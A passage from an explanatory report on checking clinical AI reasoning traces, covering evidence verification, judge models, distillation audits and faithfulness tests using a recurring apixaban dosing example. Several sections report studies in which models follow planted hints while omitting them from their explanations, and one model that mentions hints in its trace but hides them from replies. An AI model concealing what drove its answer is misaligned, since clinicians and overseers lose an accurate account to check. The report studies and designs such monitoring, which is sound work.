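When c and p₁ are both higher than p₀, the formula gives the same verdict as checking whether p₁ is at least c. Here it is not, because 0.7 is less than 0.9. The difference in bits shows how large the shortfall is. Removing the passage is still useful because it reveals citations that make no difference, for which p₁ equals p₀ and the observed evidence is zero.

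The distance also ignores direction. If the passage had lowered the verifier's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the observed evidence would again be 0.53 bits and the claim would meet its budget, although the passage is evidence against the claim. The full procedure should catch this case because the verifier also labels contradicted claims, but software that uses only the formula should require p₁ to be higher than p₀.

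Karim and colleagues tested the method with a fixed target of 0.75 in place of the model's stated confidence. On synthetic tasks in which a small model had to recall a value from far back in a long text, answers that passed were 99.5% accurate and flagged answers were 63.7% accurate. On questions about long reading passages, the method flagged at least three-quarters of the answers, though about 60% of those flagged were correct. Answers that passed were 81% to 83% accurate. The researchers did not test the method on medical tasks. It also needs the verifier's token probabilities, which some hosted models don't provide.

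The test wouldn't catch the old weight either. Suppose the model is 0.9 confident that the patient weighs 68 kg, and the 2024 note raises the verifier's probability from 0.05 to 0.95. The claim needs 3.4 bits and the note provides 3.8, so it passes. (The paper gives the requirement, from 0.05 to 0.9, as 3.2 bits, but its formula gives 3.4.) The note is strong evidence for a weight that is no longer correct. If the context also includes today's weight, the verifier's probability should fall, but only if the verifier accounts for the dates.

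### The Glasgow audit of a distilled model

A hospital that wants to read raw reasoning traces may run a small open-weight model. Developers often train such models by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a larger "teacher". In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked how distillation affects the traces. They trained a student, Qwen3-8B, on the reasoning that a teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote about MedQA examination questions.

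The training improved the student's results on the usual measures. The researchers had the student answer each of the 1,273 test questions 64 times and took the most common answer. The accuracy of these most common answers rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. The accuracy of single answers rose less, from 72.9% to 76.3%, and the student's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

The audit covered the first of the 64 traces for each question, split into steps by a fixed rule. The judge model, Kimi-K2.6, received the question, the correct answer and one step at a time. It was told to ignore tone and fluency and label the factual content as correct, wrong or uncertain. The share of wrong steps, excluding uncertain ones, rose from 30.6% before distillation to 50.3% after it. In the teacher's own traces, it was 17.3%.

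Even on the 784 questions that the student got right both before and after training, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Developers who keep only traces with correct answers as training data would therefore still keep many false statements.

The votes help explain how accuracy could rise while reasoning got worse. Distillation turned 159 wrong votes into right ones and 40 right votes into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159 gains, the correct option had already been the student's second most common answer, so a modest shift between options was enough to change the result. The vote counts only the chosen letter and does not check the medical statements in the reasoning. The student may have learned to write like its teacher without the knowledge to fill in the details.

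Three other sets of verdicts on the traces point in the same direction, but the error rates differ widely.

| Grader | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6, all questions | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B, 500 questions | 18.2% | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| GLM-4-32B, 500 questions | 9.7% | 17.3% | 6.9% |
| Clinical expert, 150 steps | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

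The expert graded the steps without knowing which model had written them, and the researchers weighted the results to match the full set of traces. This is the most important check because it doesn't rely on a language model. But one person graded only 150 steps across three models, so the 13-point gap is imprecise.

The two smaller judges, GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B, agreed only moderately (kappa 0.434) on the steps they both labelled, and they left more than half of the steps undecided. If all the undecided steps were correct, the increase in errors would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan, so these two judges add little evidence that errors increased. The same assumption hardly affects Kimi's result, since Kimi left only 9% of steps undecided.

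This is why Jiang and colleagues claim only that the share of wrong steps rose after distillation, not how large it is. Before distillation, the judges marked between 10% and 31% of the student's steps as wrong, depending on the judge. How the researchers split the traces mattered as much. When they split the traces for 500 questions into sentence-based chunks, Kimi marked 60.1% of the chunks as wrong before distillation and 77.5% after, because a longer chunk can contain several claims. A judge that is too harsh on both sets of traces will overstate both rates but may still correctly show which is higher.

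That argument fails if the judge is harsher on one style of writing. The student wrote numbered lists before training and smoother prose afterwards, so the researchers had Kimi rewrite each set in the other's style and grade the results. The gap was still 18.6 points. They also hid the correct answer from the judge, and the rates on 500 questions were 28.8% before training and 46.2% after. In steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis, the error rate had risen from 31.1% to 61.8%, but with the answer hidden it rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. A judge that has the answer may mark down a reasonable alternative just because it turned out to be wrong.

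The effect varied between student models. Larger Qwen students, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed smaller increases, and a weaker student, Mistral-7B, made fewer wrong steps after distillation. A distilled model doesn't necessarily reason badly, but a higher examination score isn't evidence that its traces have improved. A hospital has to grade the traces before and after any change of model, with the same judge and the same way of splitting steps.

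### Planted errors in oncology documents

Researchers can measure detection more directly by planting errors in documents and counting how many a checker finds. May, Nokodian and colleagues did this with synthetic cancer cases in a study published in *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics*. According to Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors planted in complex discharge summaries, and OpenAI's o4-mini found 87.8% at its high setting. Oncology specialists found 47.8% on average, and Gemma 3 27B, a local model, found 35.6%. The errors included wrong chemotherapy regimens and mismatched laboratory values.

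The specialists' result is a good reason not to rely on human reading alone. The local model's result matters to hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own systems, although newer open-weight models may do better.

These detection rates probably overstate how well the same models would do on reasoning traces. A planted error often contradicts something else in the document, so a careful reader can find it without outside information. The apixaban trace is internally consistent, and a checker can find the contradiction only if it also has today's weight. Somewhat older judge models did far worse on GPT-4's reasoning about real oncology notes, where many of the errors were missing steps.

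Errors are also more common in tests that plant them than in practice, which makes false alarms look less important than they are. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* deals with this problem in radiology, where real errors are so rare that many of a model's alarms are false.

### Blind spots that judge and model share

A second model is useful only if it catches errors the first one missed. If two judges each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of errors will get past both. If they miss the same errors, the figure stays at 20%. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes probably overlap, and a judge may well accept a false medical claim that it would have made itself.

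Judges can also favour text written by models. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4 judge that scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when human readers preferred the human versions. They also describe a panel of smaller models from different families that agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, though the questions were general, not medical. In another study they review, a single well-prompted judge did better than a panel at evaluating summaries of patient records.

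When a panel of models votes on whether a statement is supported, the voting rule affects which mistakes the panel makes. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, five models checked facts in summaries of cancer research. The panel agreed most with experts (kappa 0.67) when it accepted a fact only if four of the five models supported it. Using more models reduced the number of unsupported facts the panel accepted. A stricter rule will usually also reject more true statements, so the right threshold depends on how much time reviewers have.

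A mixed panel doesn't help when all its members receive the same faulty input. If the software gives five judges only the 2024 note, all five will accept 68 kg, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. To catch this kind of error, the checker has to fetch its own evidence from the record instead of relying on the passages the model used.

### What a validation set needs

Before a hospital relies on any of these checkers, it should test them on reasoning traces for which it knows the right verdicts. The traces should come from the model it plans to use, concern its own patients, and include whatever errors occur naturally. The hospital can add planted errors to test for rare but dangerous problems, such as an outdated weight before a dosing decision. It should report those results separately, because they show whether a checker can find an error but not how often its alarms will be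 right.

At least two clinicians should label each claim independently, with a third to settle disagreements. They shouldn't see the checker's verdict or how the case turned out, since the outcome won't be available to the checker during care. They also need to list what each trace should have contained, or the labels can't be used to measure omissions. The hospital should keep the original labels as well as the final ones, because the original labels show how closely clinicians agree with each other on each kind of claim, and a checker can't be expected to agree with them more closely than that.

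The set also has to contain enough errors. If a checker finds 45 of 50 errors, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If 2% of claims are wrong, finding 50 errors means labelling about 2,500 claims. At the pace of the VeriFact study, with three clinicians labelling each claim, that would take about 300 clinician-hours. A hospital can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the claims that the checker flags, as long as it also labels a random sample of those that passed, to find errors the checker missed, and weights the results accordingly.

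The results apply only to the version of the checker that the hospital tested. A new judge model, a reworded prompt or a different way of splitting steps can change the error rate on the same traces, so the hospital should rerun the test set after each such change. It should also withhold some labelled cases from the developers, so that nobody tunes the prompt to the cases later used to test it.

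## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the answer

A checker can confirm every statement in a trace without learning whether those statements influenced the answer. In the apixaban case, the model might have chosen 5 mg because most patients take 5 mg, and then written a comparison with the label's criteria to support it. To find out, an auditor has to change something and run the model again.

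A convincing explanation is plausible but not necessarily faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) split faithfulness into four criteria. The stated steps must matter to the answer, and the answer must depend on them rather than on something unstated. The account must include every important cause, though not every internal computation. The reasoning should also be sound, but they relax this criterion because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. The apixaban trace uses an outdated weight, but it would be faithful if the model did compare 68 kg with the cutoff and choose the dose on that basis.

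Researchers often assume that a model's chain-of-thought is faithful. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought, and 21.7% of them relied on it as an account of the model's computation. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers, which the team checked more closely.

### Four kinds of test

Most current tests build on two 2023 studies, which Barez and colleagues summarize. Turpin and colleagues biased the prompt, for instance by always putting the correct option in the same position, and found that models followed the pattern without mentioning it. Lanham and colleagues deleted or corrupted parts of the reasoning trace and checked whether the answer changed.

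In a planted-hint test, the auditor asks a question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint towards a different answer, such as a line in the notes saying that a cardiologist prefers 5 mg. Only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer count:

acknowledgement rate = switches in which the trace acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

In the second kind of test, the auditor removes a step from the model's trace, or replaces the whole text with "...", and lets the model finish from the edited version. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the deleted text. This test requires the raw trace and a way to feed an edited version back, which in practice means an open-weight model. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited trace may look unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change for that reason alone.

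The third kind of test deletes a finding from the question or changes a value, then has the model write a new trace. It works on any model, including closed ones.

Causal mediation analysis is the most informative and the most demanding. It measures how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, calculate two effects, each averaged over many questions:

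direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The question is x without the hint and x_h with it, the model's traces for these are c and c_h, and p is the probability that the model then gives the hinted answer. Suppose the chart gives today's weight of 58 kg and the hint is the line about the cardiologist. With neither the line nor its trace, the probability of 5 mg is 0.05. Adding the line but keeping the trace written without it raises the probability to 0.15, so the direct effect is 0.10. Removing the line but keeping the trace written with it gives 0.65, so the indirect effect is 0.60. Most of the line's influence passed through the trace, which can happen even if the trace never mentions the cardiologist.

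### Three closed models on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, all since superseded. It reports three experiments on the same 100 MedQA questions and a fourth with human raters.

In the first experiment, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and had to quote the exact words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. This belongs to the third kind of test, because it removes a fact from the question and lets the model reason afresh, although the researchers describe it as removing a reasoning step.

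| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full question | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy after a deletion | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Deletions that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Correct answers: deletions that made them wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Wrong answers: deletions that made them correct | 31% | 14% | 22% |

From the last two rows, Afolabi and colleagues conclude that deletions improved predictions more often than they harmed them, and that the stated reasons were therefore often unfaithful. But the two rows cover very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, so deletions spoiled about 4.6 answers (5% of 92) and corrected about 2.5 (31% of 8). The same calculation gives 9.5 spoiled and 2.0 corrected for Claude, and 8.0 and 2.4 for Gemini, which fits the fall in all three models' accuracy. Some of the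 wrong answers might also have been corrected if the models had answered the same questions again. The models ran at default settings, which usually allow some randomness, and the researchers don't report repeating the unaltered questions.

Only about one deletion in ten changed the answer, but this could happen even if the model used its stated reasons. In the example that Afolabi and colleagues print, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, and the correct answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome. They delete "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still includes his several hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the hair and blood smear still point to the same disease. A model that used all of these findings would give the same answer. Jiang and colleagues note more generally in their review that deleting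 one step can't distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound on causal influence.

In the second experiment, three worked examples in the prompt all had the correct answer at position B. This pattern had almost no effect. When B was wrong, the models chose it in only 1% to 2% of cases, and no explanation mentioned position. The older models in Turpin's study lost up to 36% of their accuracy to biased prompts, so a weakness in one generation of models may not appear in the next.

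Hints had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a line saying that a particular wrong option was correct, Claude chose that option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 26%. A program that searched for phrases acknowledging the hint, such as "based on the hint", found them in 51% of Claude's explanations and in none of the other two models'. Claude followed the hint equally often whether or not its explanation acknowledged it. The true rates of acknowledgement may be higher, because the prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning and the program would have missed references to the hint in other words.

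In the fourth experiment, five physicians and ten laypeople rated each model's answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians gave ChatGPT 4.19 out of 5 for completeness and Gemini 2.98. The laypeople's ratings of trustworthiness differed far less, at 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.83 for Gemini. The laypeople also found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand. None of these ratings measures faithfulness, because nobody can see from an answer what produced it. They do show that laypeople put similar trust in answers that physicians consider unequal.

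### Right answer, wrong reason?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied a similar test to six models, five of them open-weight, on 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered a question and listed the key clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their causal faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer:

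CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

C is the set of cited concepts, A(q) is the model's answer to the full question, and A(q without c) is its answer with concept c deleted. If a model cites five concepts and three of the deletions change its answer, the score is 0.6.

The average score was 0.233, so by this measure 23.3% of the cited concepts drove the answer. Correct answers scored 0.212 and incorrect ones 0.398. Bolla and colleagues call this gap the correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts, then justify them with plausible clinical language.

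Redundant evidence could produce the same pattern. An examination question that most models get right usually contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so removing one makes little difference. A harder question may depend on a single finding. The scores rose with difficulty, which fits this explanation, though only 23 questions counted as hard. Bolla and colleagues list redundant cues among their limitations, but still describe the 23.3% as the share of concepts that were "causally necessary". That wording is accurate only if "necessary" means that nothing else in the question could support the same answer. The model may still have used the other 76.7% of concepts.

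A second problem is that some answers will change even if the question doesn't, because a language model usually picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. To measure this effect, a study needs an unablated control, in which the researchers repeat the original question and count the changes. Bolla and colleagues describe no such control for their deletions. They report a temperature of 0.7 for a separate experiment, in which they asked every question ten times, but they don't give one for the queries after a deletion.

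That separate experiment shows how large the problem could be. Answer consistency is the share of the ten runs that gave the most common answer, and it averaged 0.73 for OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model. Two runs agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, where each p is the probability of one option. This sum can't exceed the largest p, so two runs should disagree at least 1 − 0.73 = 27% of the time. If the queries after a deletion also ran at a temperature of 0.7, chance alone could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's faithfulness score of 0.28.

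Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each question three times without changing the clinical details, which provides a rough control from their own data.

| Model | Minimum change expected on repetition at 0.7 | Answers changed after rewording | Answers changed after deleting a cited concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
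| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For three of the six models, deleting a supposedly important concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. The comparison isn't exact, because rewording is a bigger edit than deleting a phrase and the rewriting model may have accidentally altered some details. For DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini, deletions had an effect beyond both controls. The average of 23.3% combines both groups of models.

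The paper's worked example, a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, raises the same doubt. Two of the three concepts that count as causal, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's own conclusions and don't appear in the case as printed. The answer changed even though there was apparently nothing to delete from the patient's description.

Instability would also widen the gap between correct and incorrect answers, because a model tends to be less consistent on questions it gets wrong. A better score would subtract the rate at which answers change under a control edit, ideally one that deletes an irrelevant phrase of similar length. Until someone repeats the experiment with such a control, neither the 23.3% nor the correctness paradox is good evidence that models invent their reasons.

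### Consistent answers and models that agree

Bolla and colleagues argue against using repetition as an easy test of reasoning, as hospitals may be tempted to do, because a model can give the same answer ten times without a firm basis for it. Across 900 combinations of model and question, more consistent answers had lower faithfulness scores (rank correlation −0.466). On the questions that MiniMax answered most consistently, only 4.3% of deletions changed its answer.

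This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since an answer that varies by chance will also vary after a deletion. Their practical advice is still sound, because a model can make the same mistake consistently. Given only the 2024 note, the model in the apixaban case would probably recommend 5 mg every time.

Agreement between models has the same weakness, since the models may all have received the same old weight. The six models gave the same answer in 81.2% of pairwise comparisons, but their lists of key concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. The overlap is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two, so two lists of five that share one concept overlap by 1/9, or 11%. Bolla and colleagues read the low overlap as a sign that models reach the same answer for different reasons. But when a single model answered the same question repeatedly,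 its lists overlapped by only about 3% to 14%. Much of the difference between lists probably comes from wording, since "cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel" would count as two concepts. The figures therefore can't establish whether the models reasoned differently.

### Why deleting the weight proves nothing

The apixaban rule shows the weakness of deletion tests. Suppose a model follows the label perfectly, reports its reasoning faithfully and treats a missing value as a criterion the patient doesn't meet. The table shows the dose it gives for three versions of the 82-year-old patient when an auditor deletes each value in turn.

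| Weight and creatinine in the prompt | Nothing deleted | Age deleted | Weight deleted | Creatinine deleted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 kg, 1.1 mg/dL | 5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg | 0 |
| 58 kg, 1.1 mg/dL | 2.5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg | 2.5 mg | 0.67 |
| 58 kg, 1.6 mg/dL | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 0 |

The model is equally faithful in every row, but its score ranges from 0 to 0.67. In the first row, which matches the flawed trace, only age meets its criterion. The recorded weight of 68 kg does not, so deleting it still leaves one criterion met and the model still recommends the full dose. An auditor who trusted the score would conclude that the weight played no part, although it produced the wrong dose. In the last row, the patient meets all three criteria and any two would be enough, so deleting any one value does not change the dose.

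Substituting a value avoids this problem. If the auditor replaces 68 kg with 58 kg, the dose should change to 2.5 mg under the stated reasoning. If the dose stays at 5 mg, the model isn't using the weight in the way its trace describes. Replacing 68 kg with 72 kg provides a control, because the dose shouldn't change. The auditor has to change every mention of the weight, and anything calculated from it, or the model's answer may reflect the contradiction instead of the new weight.

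A change to 2.5 mg still doesn't prove that the model applied the label's rule, because it may simply reduce doses for small, elderly patients. Two further runs, at 59 kg and 61 kg, would help separate these explanations. The dose should differ between the two weights if the model is applying the rule, but probably wouldn't if it is responding to a vague impression of frailty. Jiang and colleagues also caution that a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

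Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, a test set built on this principle that contains 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. The two cases in each pair differ in one clinical detail that changes the correct diagnosis, and models often keep the diagnosis that fitted the original case. Writing such pairs takes clinical knowledge, because the writer has to know how the change affects the correct answer. A program can generate pairs for a dosing rule, but for a discharge decision, clinicians may agree only on whether a new finding makes discharge more or less appropriate.

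### Does an unmentioned hint prove unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, because a model combines many influences at once and any short account has to leave some out. They planted three kinds of hint in general-knowledge questions: a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's formatting, and black squares marking one option. With three small open-weight models, at least 80% of the traces that led to a hinted answer did not acknowledge the hint.

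The researchers then ran other tests on those same traces. Replacing the trace with "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. Training the smallest Llama model to forget single steps of the trace changed its answer in at least half of the cases they could test. Mediation analysis also showed that part of the hint's influence on the answer passed through traces that never mentioned the hint. The paper's automated judge was poor at recognizing acknowledgements of the hint (36% precision and 31% recall), but the results held when the researchers kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

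Another of their arguments is less convincing. They generated many traces per question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this rate reached nearly 90% for one model with 16 traces, which they interpret as a sign that the model tends to leave the hint out for brevity. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of the 16 would still mention it 89% of the time, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. A clinician, who reads only one trace, would then see no mention of the professor 87% of the time.

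In a one-sentence reply, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but say that any notable amount of it remains dangerous. They could have made a better reply from their own criteria, which allow a faithful account to leave out minor influences but not important causes. A hint that changed the answer is an important cause. Much of the dispute is about terminology, since Zaman and Srivastava would call the omission incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness.

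For a hospital, both sides are partly right. If the cardiologist's remark led to the 5 mg dose but the trace mentions only age, weight and creatinine, the clinician will check the wrong things, whatever the omission is called. But traces are still worth reading when the acknowledgement rate is low, because the mediation results suggest that the text often helps produce the answer, so an error in it may well have affected the dose.

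Newer results suggest that reasoning models acknowledge hints more often than earlier studies implied. Barez and colleagues report that, in a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 general and scientific questions with six kinds of hint, at a temperature of 0. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted them. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, though Young's hints were more explicit than those in the 2025 study.

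The rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Across all cases, the rate was 69.7% according to one judge model and 82.6% according to a method that began with a keyword search. For hints that cited an expert's opinion, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. The keyword method counted any mention of the expert, even if the trace didn't show how much the opinion mattered, while the judge model had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that opinion.

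By the stricter measure, models acknowledged a claim about their own earlier answer least often (35.5%) and the expert's opinion second least often. They most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as an answer obtained through unauthorized access (79.4%). This ranking is a concern for medicine because real charts contain many earlier decisions and senior colleagues' opinions, which resemble the two hints that models acknowledged least.

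Young also used keywords alone to compare the trace with the reply that a user sees. About 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of replies did. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its replies. Young describes this as suppression, though a reply may leave out the hint just because it is short. In the study of closed models, Afolabi and colleagues could see only the explanations that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote in their replies, so the absence of acknowledgements there doesn't show that the hidden reasoning left out the hint too.

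### Which tests to run, and when

Most of these tests estimate how often a model behaves in a certain way, so a hospital should run them before deployment, on past or invented cases. It should plant the kinds of suggestion its own charts contain, such as a previous dose or a consultant's opinion, and count how often the model follows them and how often it says so in its explanation. The first number matters more because, in the study by Afolabi and colleagues, acknowledging a wrong hint didn't make Claude any less likely to follow it.

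| Test | Access needed | Before deployment | On a live case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hints | Prompt and reply | Yes | No; the result is a rate over many cases |
| Deleting facts | Prompt and reply | Yes, with unaltered repeats | Only a change is informative |
| Substituting facts | Prompt and reply, plus an expected result | Yes, especially near cutoffs | Yes, for one or two deciding values |
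| Editing the trace | Raw trace, and a way to resume from it | Yes, for open-weight models | Rarely |
| Causal mediation | The same, plus token probabilities | Yes, for open-weight models | No |

Substitution is the most useful test for a single patient. The software would change the value in a copy of the case, so that the altered value never reaches the chart, and would repeat the original question to measure how much the answer varies by chance. Suppose the model recommends 5 mg in all five runs when the weight is 68 kg and 2.5 mg in all five when it is 58 kg. If the weight made no difference, a split this clean would occur in fewer than one in 250 such tests. Ten runs take time, but they can be done in parallel.

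Deletion has a narrower use during care. If the chart contains a consultant's opinion, software can remove it and ask the model again. If the answer reliably changes and the explanation never mentioned the opinion, the clinician should know that the advice partly repeats a colleague's view. The opinion may have mattered even if the answer stays the same, because the other evidence could have been enough on its own.

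None of these tests would reveal that 68 kg is out of date. Substitution can show that the dose depends on the weight, so the clinician knows which number to confirm, but looking up the latest weight is quicker. Live tests of faithfulness are better kept for decisions without a written rule, such as whether to send a patient home, where the clinician needs to know which findings the advice depends on.

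## Running the checks in the time available

Checking the apixaban patient's weight against her chart takes one database query, but testing whether the model used the weight to choose the dose takes ten runs of the model. A clinician waiting for the answer may have time only for the query, so the hospital must decide in advance which checks have to finish before an answer appears and which can wait.

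### How long a decision can wait

Decisions during resuscitation take seconds. If an adult is unresponsive and not breathing normally, the American Heart Association's *Part 7* (2025), a guideline on basic life support, tells health professionals to feel for a pulse for no more than 10 seconds before assuming cardiac arrest. Nobody can read a reasoning trace in that time. Software can check a drug dose against a patient's weight it has already retrieved, but most other checks have to wait until the resuscitation is over.

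Checks on an emergency order have to finish within minutes. For septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure dangerously low, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) recommend giving antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within an hour of recognizing the shock. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they suggest a rapid investigation, and treatment within three hours if the concern persists. They rate the evidence for both time limits as very low certainty. A 13-second audit would take less than half a percent of the hour for septic shock, though staff also have to order, prepare and give the drug in that time. Clinicians' willingness to wait for the advice before acting without it sets a tighter limit.

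The same guideline shows why quick checks matter in an emergency. It suggests giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, usually calculated from the patient's actual weight. Using the old weight of 68 kg instead of 58 kg would give the apixaban patient an extra 300 mL.

Checks at discharge can usually take hours, so speed is rarely the main constraint. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) describes software that needs about 0.19 seconds per hospital stay on consumer hardware, though it predicts readmissions and doesn't audit reasoning. Some checks are still too slow. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), comparing one clinical note with the tables in the patient's record took Gemini 2.5 Flash about 3 hours, open-weight models about 9 hours, and people about 12 hours.

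The table matches checks to these three time limits. The assignments are a judgement based on the timings in this section.

| Decision | Time allowed | Before anyone acts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation | Seconds | Rules applied to values already fetched | Everything else |
| Emergency order | Minutes | Rules, local classifiers, judge models called in parallel | Ablation, most human review |
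| Discharge | Hours | All of these, plus substitution tests and a human reviewer | Comparison of whole notes with the record |

The apixaban order is not an emergency, but the clinician is probably waiting at the screen, so it belongs in the middle row.

### Holding the answer or checking alongside

The strictest synchronous design checks every step before the model writes the next one. *SAFE* (2026) does this for questions that combine several facts. A second model either accepts each step or explains what is wrong with it, and the first model revises any step that was not accepted. This can stop an error from spreading to later steps, but the first model has to wait for every check.

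Suppose a trace has n steps, and each takes g seconds to write and c seconds to check. If no step needs revision, the total time is

step by step: n(g + c)

alongside: ng + c

The second formula assumes that each check starts as soon as its step is complete. If each of eight steps takes 2 seconds to write and 1 second to check, the first design takes 24 seconds in total and the second takes 17. Writing alone takes 16 seconds, so the audit adds 8 seconds in the first design and 1 second in the second.

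In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) built a system of the second kind. At intervals it starts a separate run of the model to extract values from the unfinished trace, and ordinary code tests them against written rules. Each rule returns true, false or unknown. If a rule returns false, the system discards everything the model wrote after that point, adds an explanation of the error and lets the model continue. A trace that breaks no rules finishes as quickly as it would without checks, provided there is enough spare computing capacity that the extra runs don't compete with the main one for processors.

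Bhat and colleagues' system checks the trace while the model keeps writing, but if the model tries to change something outside the trace, such as a customer's account, the system blocks the action until the check has finished. A hospital could do the same. An error in a trace harms nobody while the model is still writing, but a model should have to wait for the check before it places an order or edits a medication list. Bhat and colleagues tested their system on puzzles and customer-service tasks, not on clinical work.

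### Checking while the model writes

Checks that finish while the model is still writing its trace add no delay. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) checked mathematics this way. Their software tests each complete equation numerically on an ordinary processor while the model continues writing on a graphics processor. If the two sides of an equation don't match, the software cuts the text after the faulty line, adds a sentence giving the mismatch, and lets the model try again.

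Each check took 22 to 25 milliseconds. On 2,700 problems, the accuracy of three open-weight models rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, and the models wrote 6% to 7% more text. The gains came from answers in which the software had found an error.

However, the method tests each equation without using the original problem. To catch the old weight in the apixaban trace, a hospital's version would have to recognize "weight 68 kg" in the text and query the record. It would also need the raw trace as the model writes it, which the large commercial providers withhold. The software words the sentence it adds as if the model were doubting its own work, so the log has to mark that sentence as inserted, or a reviewer may credit the model with noticing its own mistake.

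The check can also run inside an open-weight model. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) adds small trained components to the model's upper layers, so that a single pass produces the next token and scores the text for safety. This adds less than 2% to latency. In *FreoStream* (2026), a fast check of each token triggers a slower judge when it flags a problem, and generation stops only if the judge also flags it. Requiring both should reduce false alarms, but the judge can miss a real problem that the fast check caught. Both systems look for unsafe content in general and don't check whether medical statements are true.

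### Rules first, then a small local model

Much of the delay in an audit comes from sending text to a judge model in the cloud. In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026) measured how much time a hospital might save by running simpler checks on its own server. Both work for Google Cloud, which sells access to the cloud judge in their comparison.

Their clearest case for trying rules first is detecting names, dates and other details that identify a patient. Fixed text patterns classified 98.50% of the test queries correctly and took 0.05 milliseconds per query. The cloud judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, classified 99.64% correctly but took about a second per query.

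The researchers' main test used 1,000 synthetic messages from a fictional health company's assistant, half of which broke one of four rules. The assistant must not reveal identifying details, diagnose or recommend specific drugs, write above the level of a ten-year-old, or criticize the company. They trained a local classifier with 335 million parameters on part of the set and tested it on the rest, repeating this until it had classified every message.

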